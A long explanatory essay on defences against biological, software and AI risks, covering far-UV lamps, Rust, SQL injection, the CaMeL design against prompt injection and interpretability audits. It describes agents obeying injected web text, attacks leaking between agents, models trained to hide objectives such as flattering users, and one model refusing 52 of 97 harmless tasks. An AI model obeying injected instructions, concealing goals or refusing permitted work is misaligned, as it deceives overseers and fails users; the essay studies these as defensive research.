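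Older ultraviolet lamps, which must point away from people, have been tested for their effect on infections, with mixed results. On a tuberculosis ward in Lima, 35 per cent of guinea pigs breathing untreated ward air became infected, compared with 9.5 per cent when the lamps were on. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia schools in 1941, 13 per cent of susceptible children caught measles in classrooms with lamps, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials mostly failed to repeat this result, apparently because children also infected each other outside the classroom, for example on buses. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections with germicidal lamps in shared areas, a difference that could be due to chance.

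### Why clean air may not stop an outbreak

Two calculations help to explain why a large effect in a chamber can become a small one in a town. In the first, someone who breathes in an average of d infectious doses has a roughly 1 − e^(−d) chance of infection.

| Average doses breathed in | Chance of infection | Chance after removing 90% of the germs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
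| 10 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Removing 90% of the germs prevents nearly 90% of infections when exposure is light, but only about a third when it is heavy. Esvelt therefore expects that the lamps available in 2022 would not have contained an outbreak of a disease as contagious as measles.

The other calculation concerns coverage. Let R be the number of people each case infects, s the share of infections that happen in protected buildings, and e the share of those that the defence prevents. Each case then infects

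R × (1 − s × e)

others, and the outbreak shrinks if this is below 1. If R is 3, 60 per cent of infections happen in protected buildings, and the defence prevents 90 per cent of those, each case still infects 1.38 people. If masks prevent 30 per cent of the remaining infections, the figure falls to 0.97. Neither measure is enough alone, but together they end the outbreak.

Coverage will probably be incomplete while the lamps are so expensive. In 2022 they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 a worker if each worker has 10 square metres. Esvelt puts the economic loss from common infections in the United States at about $2,000 a worker each year, so at those prices an employer would break even only if the lamps prevented at least half of that loss. He expects light-emitting diodes to be cheaper eventually, but they would first have to become at least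 50 times more efficient.

### Early warning

Stockpiled respirators are useful only if somebody knows when to hand them out. Ordinary tests look for particular germs, but with untargeted sequencing, analysts don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. The method reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and analysts look for any sequence that is growing exponentially.

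Patel and colleagues estimate what it would take to detect a germ that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms. Laboratories would read 145 billion short fragments of genetic material a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, and 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. A government could set this up alone, and other countries would benefit from its warnings.

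The best real-world result comes from San Diego, where researchers sequenced wastewater and found new variants of the COVID-19 virus up to 14 days before clinical testing did. They knew which virus to look for, so their task was easier than detecting an unknown one. An early warning prevents infections only if someone acts on it, but if cases double every three days, a government that responds 14 days earlier faces about one twenty-fifth as many infections. AI can help to recognise dangerous sequences, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that biased samples and incomplete databases can mislead it, and recommends confirming its alerts with laboratory tests and human experts.

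### What AI changes

AI could help attackers by giving them knowledge they lack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks representing the skills an attacker would need. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with access to AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it.

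The AI users got further with most of the intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit, but it makes a very large one unlikely for those models and users.

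On computer-based tasks, however, Zhang (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI seems to supply knowledge more easily than practical skill. Both findings are about people without training, and trained scientists may need much less practical help. Gounder reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are also well over a year old, and newer ones are far more capable.

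Controls on the AI itself are patchy. Developers can filter training data, teach models to refuse, and restrict who may use specialised biological tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The Commission on Biodefense notes that no federal rule requires American developers to test for biological risk before release.

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities. Suppose natural epidemics of a similar size have a 2 per cent chance each year. At the higher estimate, controls that stopped every attacker would remove 1.5 of the 3.5 percentage points of total risk, and a general defence that stopped half of all epidemics would remove 1.75. At the lower estimate, the controls would remove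 0.3 points and the defence 1.15. General defences do better in this rough comparison, but it leaves out cost and severity, which both favour controls. Screening is far cheaper than refitting a country's buildings, and a deliberate epidemic could be much worse than a natural one.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, who found that biology currently favours attack. Four of the five asymmetries they describe help the attacker. Germs spread faster than companies can develop vaccines, an attack costs much less than the response, defenders must prepare for many threats while an attacker picks one, and an attacker can keep trying after failures. Defenders have better access to money, equipment and open science, but this advantage may shrink.

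Most of these disadvantages apply more to vaccines and drugs than to clean air. An air filter is already running when an outbreak begins, and it works against many threats. It also doesn't have to stop every infection, because an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. General defences therefore weaken three of the attacker's four advantages. The defender still has the cost disadvantage, although a building's owner also benefits from fewer colds each winter.

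The experts at Livermore were more optimistic than RAND, and generally thought new technologies benefited defence on balance. They expected bioterrorism to remain rare, partly because most groups want attacks that are immediately visible and easy to attribute. RAND's and Livermore's views are compatible if attack has the advantage now but defence is improving faster. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also written that attack has the advantage in biology, but that it is "conceivable" that technology could shift the balance.

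Different attackers call for different measures. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis in which cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, whereas a state has its own laboratories and mostly has to be deterred. General defences can help deter states, since a state gains less by attacking people who are hard to infect, as RAND argued in August 2026 (reported in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But Esvelt thinks nothing would deter people who simply want to kill as many as possible, so screening has to keep materials from them and general defences have to limit the damage if screening fails.

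### Mirror-image bacteria

General defences may not be enough against a threat that does not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. (The name has nothing to do with mirroring strategies.)

In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror-image bacterium. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and might largely fail to detect a mirror-image one. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Adamala and her colleagues thought creating such a bacterium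 was at least ten years away.

A filter would still stop a mirror-image bacterium, because filters do not depend on the handedness of molecules. Patel and colleagues examined an airborne germ that multiplies and persists in the environment, though they did not discuss mirror-image bacteria. They suggested full-body suits and sealed shelters with filtered air as possible defences, and recommended starting with prototypes and basic research. Such measures might keep some people alive, but would not protect crops or wildlife, because people could not filter the air over fields and forests.

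This leaves restraint as the main protection, and the conditions for it are unusually good. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as drugs, but chemists can make them without a living mirror-image cell, so researchers give up little by not creating one. Nobody has a stockpile to hide or an industry to protect, and, as with smallpox, no country would gain from letting the danger persist. Adamala had been working towards a mirror-image cell and unilaterally gave up that line of research.

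The ban would still have to hold everywhere, and the work will become easier as biology advances. Scientists also disagree about how likely the worst outcome is and which earlier steps to stop. Too broad a ban could block useful medicines, but a ban on only the finished bacterium might come too late. Even without a treaty, funders and journals can refuse to support the last steps, which would make secret work slower and easier to notice.

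### How to find out

The largest gap in the evidence on far-ultraviolet lamps is whether they prevent infections in people. Esvelt proposed installing them at every site of a large organisation, switching them on at a random half, and testing everyone for infections for a year. If 30 per cent of people would otherwise catch something and the lamps prevented a fifth of those infections, a trial would need about 850 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. In practice it would need several times more, because people at the same site infect each other. Long-haul ships would be especially informative, because the crew cannot be infected elsewhere while at sea.

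Governments could test screening by having authorised inspectors place harmless orders that should be flagged, then publishing the share each company caught. The useful measure of an early-warning system is how many people have caught an ordinary new strain of influenza by the time the system detects it without being told what to look for. In Australia, researchers can compare Hendra infections near replanted forests with those near similar land that has not been replanted.

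Hong and colleagues' trial needs repeating with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices. If AI helps trained people much more than beginners, controls on materials will matter more, because advice alone does not supply the materials. No trial will show what governments intend to do with biological weapons, and the experts at Livermore could not say whether the long record of non-use will last.

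## Software security: catching attacks or removing the flaw

Software engineers can change the thing under attack, whereas governments can clean the air but cannot redesign people so that germs no longer infect them. Engineers can detect and block attacks, repair each flaw when somebody finds it, or redesign a program so that a whole kind of flaw cannot occur, which is elimination in the hierarchy of controls. They have tried all three for decades, so there is unusually good evidence on how the three compare.

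### Programs that overwrite their own memory

Suppose a program sets aside eight slots of memory for a surname and receives one with eleven letters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the program writes the last three letters over whatever it keeps in the next slots. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to take control of it. Mistakes like this are called memory-safety bugs, and Google (2025) explains that they are especially common in code that reads data from other devices.

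The older languages C and C++ leave such checks to the programmer. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, an attempt to write past the eighth slot stops the program. Rust's compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it.

Around 2019 the developers of Android, Google's operating system for phones, began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety bugs fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. The industry norm was 70 per cent. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share below 20 per cent for 2025, the most recent year with data.

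The memory-safety share can also fall because other vulnerabilities become more common, so the counts matter too. ThreatDown reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and 85 for 2022, and Google expected 36 for 2024. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. If they had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would have been 34 per cent. Most of the fall in the share therefore came from a drop in memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the redesign did not address the other kinds.

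### Why the old code could stay

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The number of bugs fell anyway because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. If a vulnerability survives for L years on average before somebody fixes it, the number per line in code that is t years old is

d(t) = d(0) × e^(−t/L).

On Android, the average lifetime of a vulnerability is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which imply 3.4 times fewer.

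A company whose programmers add 100 memory-safety bugs a year, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, would have about 250 at any time. If all its new code were memory-safe from then on, about 92 of those bugs would remain after 2.5 years and 34 after five, even if nobody replaced the old code. Google's simulation assumes less favorably that the change of language takes ten years and that the amount of unsafe code keeps growing for a while. The number of vulnerabilities still drops sharply.

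Redesign prevents new bugs, but the old code becomes safer only because people keep finding and fixing the bugs it already has. Rewriting old code would bring less benefit as the code ages, so Google has concentrated on making it easy for Rust and C++ code to work together.

### How much safer is Rust, and what does it cost?

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, the developers had found one, which they caught before release, giving a density of 0.2 per million lines. An estimate based on a single bug is unreliable, and Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if five more were hidden in it, the density would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than for C and C++.

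The one bug was in a program that reads images, in code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. An older safeguard made the bug harmless. Android's memory allocator, the part of the system that hands out memory, puts guard pages around large blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of a block crashes immediately. The crash also helped the developers notice the bug. They have kept such safeguards because an operating system cannot do without unsafe code altogether.

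Making software safer usually slows it down or takes more of programmers' time, but switching to Rust seems to improve both. Vander Stoep found that changes written in Rust spent about 25 per cent less time in review than similar changes in C++, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google could also drop an older protection that had become unnecessary for a program that draws QR codes, and the program ran 20 times faster.

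Google reported these figures about its own programme, and its engineers did not randomly choose which parts to write in Rust. However, the speed comparison uses changes of similar size, and many of the same people wrote in both languages. Like General Electric's reversible refrigerator door, the new design gives its users few reasons to go back. Android still needs security updates, though. Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, reports that the November 2026 update fixed 216 vulnerabilities, including one that could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything.

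### When a database mistakes a name for a command

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When someone searches a library catalogue for books by Austen, the website might build this command:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

If the reader types O'Brien instead, the command ends with `'O'Brien'`. The database treats the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name and tries to read the rest as part of the command. The reader only gets an error message. In an SQL injection attack, somebody deliberately types text that changes what the command does.

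One remedy is to filter what people type. The website could delete every apostrophe, but a search for the author O'Brien would then become a search for OBrien and find nothing. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert* reports that two American agencies consider such filters brittle, hard to apply across a large system, and often easy to get around.

The other remedy is a parameterised query:

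`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The website sends this command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command before it reads the name, so it treats whatever the user typed only as a name. This removes the danger, and a search for O'Brien, which a filter would have broken, now works.

Yet SQL injection has not disappeared. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, complained that manufacturers were still selling products with the flaw although it had been widely known for two decades. According to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024), attacks through one file-transfer product affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people.

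A parameterised query protects only the command in which a programmer uses it, and an attacker may need only one command where the programmer forgot to. Rust's checks apply by default, although a programmer can switch some of them off. In Haddon's terms, parameterised queries are an active measure and Rust is closer to a passive one. A good redesign may therefore do little until it becomes the default.

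### AI agents that obey what they read

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a bread recipe on the web. One page includes an instruction for AI systems to recommend a particular brand of flour, and the agent recommends it. This is a mild case of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in the text it is reading for a task. An agent that can send emails or make payments could do far more damage.

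The programmer Simon Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the flaw resembles SQL injection. In both cases, a system mixes trusted commands with untrusted text. But a database has a precise grammar that marks where a command ends, and a language model does not. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a British official explaining that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next piece of text.

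Many developers therefore try to detect malicious text or train models to ignore it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks still fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Detection-based defences have performed poorly against attackers who adapt to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that they offer no formal guarantees.

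### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that takes the same approach as a parameterised query. They assumed that a model may be fooled and designed CaMeL to limit what a fooled model can do. Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks for Bob's address to be found in their last email and for Bob to be sent a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

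1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that will fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, starts to run the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model cannot use any tools, and the planning model never sees what it read.
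4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email, which is an untrusted source.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the user's rules. If the address is unfamiliar, it may ask the user to approve it.

Nothing in the email can add a step, because the plan was complete before anyone opened it. The reading model could still return the wrong address. Willison's earlier design, from 2023, had the two models but not the last two steps, so it could have sent the reminder to a stranger. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each label in CaMeL records where a piece of data came from and who may read it, and that the rules use both. CaMeL thus removes the problem of inserted actions but still has to manage the problem of false data.

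The rules are also a weakness, because somebody has to write and update them, and a user who has to approve many actions may start approving everything. Willison admits that he has trouble with such rules even after two decades of working on software security.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a standard test of whether agents can do office work and resist prompt injection. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports testing an adapted version of CaMeL on it. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The rival's creators had no particular reason to tune CaMeL carefully, so a well-tuned version might complete more than 29.

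In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent assigns tasks to several others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | Success of attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
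| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The few attacks that still succeeded did so because the first agent copied text it had read into its instructions to the next agent, which then trusted that text. Protecting each agent separately had not protected the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps untrusted text out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against this version.

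On a separate test with 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. More capable models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data, so the loss in completed tasks may continue to shrink.

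The bottom of the table shows that none of the attacks in the test fooled GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. This doesn't establish that strong models don't need it, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large trial in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model they tried. Training a model to be cautious can also make it less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test.

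Suppose a completed task is worth $1 and CaMeL prevents 13.4 per cent of tasks from being completed. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and 1 per cent of attacks would succeed without CaMeL. CaMeL then costs 13.4 cents a task and prevents one successful attack in every 100,000 tasks, so it is worth using only if a successful attack does more than $13,400 of damage. On these invented figures, a company might use CaMeL for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that suggests recipes.

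### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

A plan is harder to write when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because where a button will be or whether a window will pop up cannot be known beforehand. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write out alternatives for what might happen. A typical plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps never ran. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

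Nobody could insert new actions into these plans, but a misleading picture on the screen could still lead the agent down the wrong branch. Rules like those for email do not help much here, because the same click may close a window or confirm a purchase. Foerster and colleagues had to fall back on checks that catch some attempts and miss others, such as asking another model to look at the same screen.

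In some jobs, an agent can't plan every step before it starts. If a manager tells an agent to deal with whatever customers ask for in their emails, the agent's job is to take instructions from strangers. A designer can restrict what customers may ask for, but this makes the agent less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that openly recommends such restrictions as a reasonable trade-off for security.

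The NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity centre, says that no product will fully remove the risk of prompt injection. The Record reports that the agency thinks there may never be a proper fix like the one for SQL injection. This is compatible with CaMeL's results, because the NCSC is describing the language model, which still confuses data with instructions inside CaMeL, while CaMeL's guarantee concerns what the surrounding software will let the model do. The guarantee covers only tasks that somebody can plan without reading untrusted text.

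### Can defenders find every flaw first?

Another approach leaves the design alone and repairs flaws faster than attackers can use them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens to this race when both sides become better at finding flaws. In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender repairs everything it finds, so the attacker is left with an average of

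S = A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only ten flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's work hardly affects the attacker. As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each can find half of all the flaws. Beyond that point, further progress helps the defender, who eventually leaves the attacker no flaws to find.

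Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that no new flaws appear. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may well find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. New flaws favour the attacker, because a defender may never catch up with a program that changes every week. Defence clearly wins only if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add them.

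Redesign makes it easier for the defender to find every flaw. If each side can find 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker is at its best point in the table, with 25 flaws left to use. If memory-safe languages and similar measures cut the total to 50, the defender finds them all and leaves none for the attacker.

### AI that finds bugs and AI that fixes them

Recent evidence on AI does not show which part of the table describes the world today. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI tools in cyberattacks. Defenders use them too. Google's AI found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was fixed before the affected version came out.

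*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the number of open vulnerabilities as a queue. Suppose ten are discovered each week and each stays open for three weeks, so 30 are open at any time. If AI makes both discovery and repair four times as fast, 40 are discovered each week and each stays open for three-quarters of a week, so 30 are still open. If only discovery becomes faster, 120 are open. In the paper's own example, speeding up both sides equally also changes nothing in the long run, while speeding up attack alone makes the system much more exposed.

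Equal speed-ups are unlikely, because defence has several steps. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models how attackers multiply while defenders discover and repair flaws, and finds that the outcome depends on the relative speeds of these processes. In its numerical example, AI speeds up repair but discovery remains the bottleneck, and the number of attacks grows without limit. Both papers use mathematical models, which show what could happen under their assumptions but not how often it does.

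Expert time is also a bottleneck. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that anyone can use a language model to write a convincing but false bug report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check it. If 200 reports arrive and each takes three hours to check, experts spend 600 hours even if only ten of the bugs are genuine. Defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, but the same paper notes that an AI agent defending a system can itself be vulnerable to prompt injection.

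*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. It argues that today's defensive tools find flaws without showing which ones attackers are likely to use, and that defenders should find out by having AI agents attack the defenders' own systems. This would help a company with many software flaws and few engineers decide what to fix first, provided it can keep the agents away from other people's systems.

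### Organisations that patch slowly

A repair protects only those who install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate about attack and defence applies to a few large technology companies but overlooks most other organisations. These "trailing-edge organisations", as they call them, run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install repairs. In a British government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 per cent had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

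This neglect may have been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer targets that pay well. If attacking a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled labour and brings in $1,000 on average, nobody will bother. If AI reduces the cost to $500, every such firm becomes worth attacking, even though its security is no worse than before.

AI also shortens the time firms have to install updates. If a firm installs an update 30 days after its release, and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs, the firm is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the firm is exposed for 28 days, and it would have to install updates within 12 days to bring its exposure back to ten. Better bug finding by suppliers could make things worse for firms that update slowly, because each published repair shows attackers where to look.

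Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more only after an attack has cost them a great deal. Even then they may spend too little, because a firm that loses its customers' data seldom pays for the harm to them, just as a factory owner may pay nothing for the harm caused by smoke. Liability or regulation could correct that. Suppliers can also install updates automatically so that users don't have to act, though a hospital will not want its machines to restart during an operation.

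Redesign would help these organisations most, because software with fewer flaws needs fewer urgent repairs, but they are also the last to get redesigned software. Android's old code became safer because Google's engineers kept fixing it, while the bugs in an unsupported program from 2010 remain.

### When redesign is the better choice

Redesign has worked best where engineers could prevent the danger with a rule that software can enforce, such as a ban on writing past the end of a block of memory. It has spread where the new design was at least as useful as the old one. Rust and parameterised queries meet both conditions, though programmers have to remember to use parameterised queries. CaMeL has an enforceable rule but makes agents substantially less useful, so it suits those with predictable tasks and access to money or private data.

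Detection is still necessary for old software, for the unsafe 4 per cent of Rust code, and for agents whose work requires them to follow instructions from strangers. It also helps protect redesigned systems, as the near miss in Android showed. A detector that misses one attack in a hundred is a poor way to keep attackers out, but it is a good alarm if the attacks it misses cannot do much harm.

For AI agents, the most useful experiment would be to pay skilled attackers to spend a fixed number of hours attacking the same agents, some protected by detectors and others by CaMeL. The attackers should be free to adapt their methods as they learn. The researchers would record how many ordinary tasks the agents completed, how often users had to approve something, and how much damage the attackers could have done. If detectors withstood the attacks, few companies would have a reason to use CaMeL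 and give up 13 per cent of their completed tasks.

The most important unknown about repair is how often defenders find the flaws that attackers find. Security teams could give current AI tools the source code of programs from just before known attacks and count how many of the exploited flaws the tools find. The programs would have to be more recent than the tools' training data, or the tools might reproduce known flaws from that data. Suppliers could also publish how many days it takes for half, and for nine-tenths, of their customers to install an update. Faster repair could protect even badly designed software if the tools found nearly all the flaws and customers updated within days, but if a tenth of customers still took months, better bug finding would do little for them.

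## Is interpretability the best answer to opaque AI systems?

Interpretability research addresses opacity directly, by trying to understand what happens inside a model. CaMeL limits the damage a fooled language model can do, even if nobody has that understanding.

### Why opacity might be behind so many risks

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI are ultimately consequences of opacity. Developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour when they do not know how a model makes its choices. They discover jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trying them, but might be able to block them all systematically if they could see inside the model. Lenders cannot use opaque models for decisions that the law requires them to explain, such as those on mortgages. Opacity also prolongs the argument about whether models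 might try to seize power. Nobody has seen a model plan to do so, and people disagree about whether the theoretical case is compelling or laughable.

Amodei compares asking a model about its own deceptions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would let developers check a model for dishonesty, power-seeking and weak safeguards, adjust its training, and scan it again. He strongly expected such a tool within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, he also favoured chip export controls, partly to give the research another year or two.

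This argument is appealing because one advance would help with several dangers, much as a guardrail helps in crashes with many causes. But the principle of targeting supports it less than it may seem to. Opacity keeps people from noticing that a model is deceptive, but it doesn't cause the deception. Once developers find a problem, they still need a fix that works. The value of interpretability therefore depends on how much it improves people's decisions, which researchers can measure.

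### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call this list an activation. A probe is the simplest tool for reading one. To find out whether a model registers that a statement is false, a researcher runs it on, say, 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones and records an activation each time. The researcher then fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. Suppose an activation is (2, −1, 3), the weights are (0.5, 1, 1) and the threshold is 2. The probe calculates

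0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 3,

which is above the threshold, so it classifies the statement as false. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the sum is still quick enough to run on everything a model does. The drawback is that a probe looks only for what the researcher has labelled. It may also pick up some other difference between the groups, for example if the false statements happened to be longer.

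A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. Its main obstacle is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Imagine a model that stores three concepts in only two numbers:

rabbit = (1, 0), Paris = (−0.5, 0.87), anger = (−0.5, −0.87).

An activation of (2, 0) could be two units of rabbit. It could also be three units of rabbit, one of Paris and one of anger, which add up to the same thing. A sparse autoencoder chooses the simpler reading because its training penalises the total amount it uses. For an activation h, it learns directions dᵢ and amounts fᵢ, none of them negative, that make

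‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation, the second is the penalty, and λ sets the balance between them.

Each direction is called a feature. People or another AI model name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Šekrst and Geld (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name may describe only something that usually accompanies the real concept. A better check is to change the feature and see what happens. When someone asks Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Texas feature becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with a California one, the model answered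 "Sacramento".

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help an auditor. They trained a Claude model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where the reward model was wrong. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the Claude model read invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

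Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but an auditor could also search the training data for the invented study. Training data is unlikely to include documents describing a real hidden objective.

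Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the audit with AI agents as the auditors, some of which had no access to the training data. They also gave some agents a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

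*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with the new tool but no training data found the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time, four to five times the baseline rate. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the audit. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented study, searching worked well and the new tool added nothing. The tool is clearly an improvement, but audits that fail more than 80 per cent of the time are still far less reliable than an MRI scan.

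### Fifty-six models with secrets

Testing a single model gives only narrow evidence. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour per investigation.

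| What the auditor could use | Investigations in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers that the auditor starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

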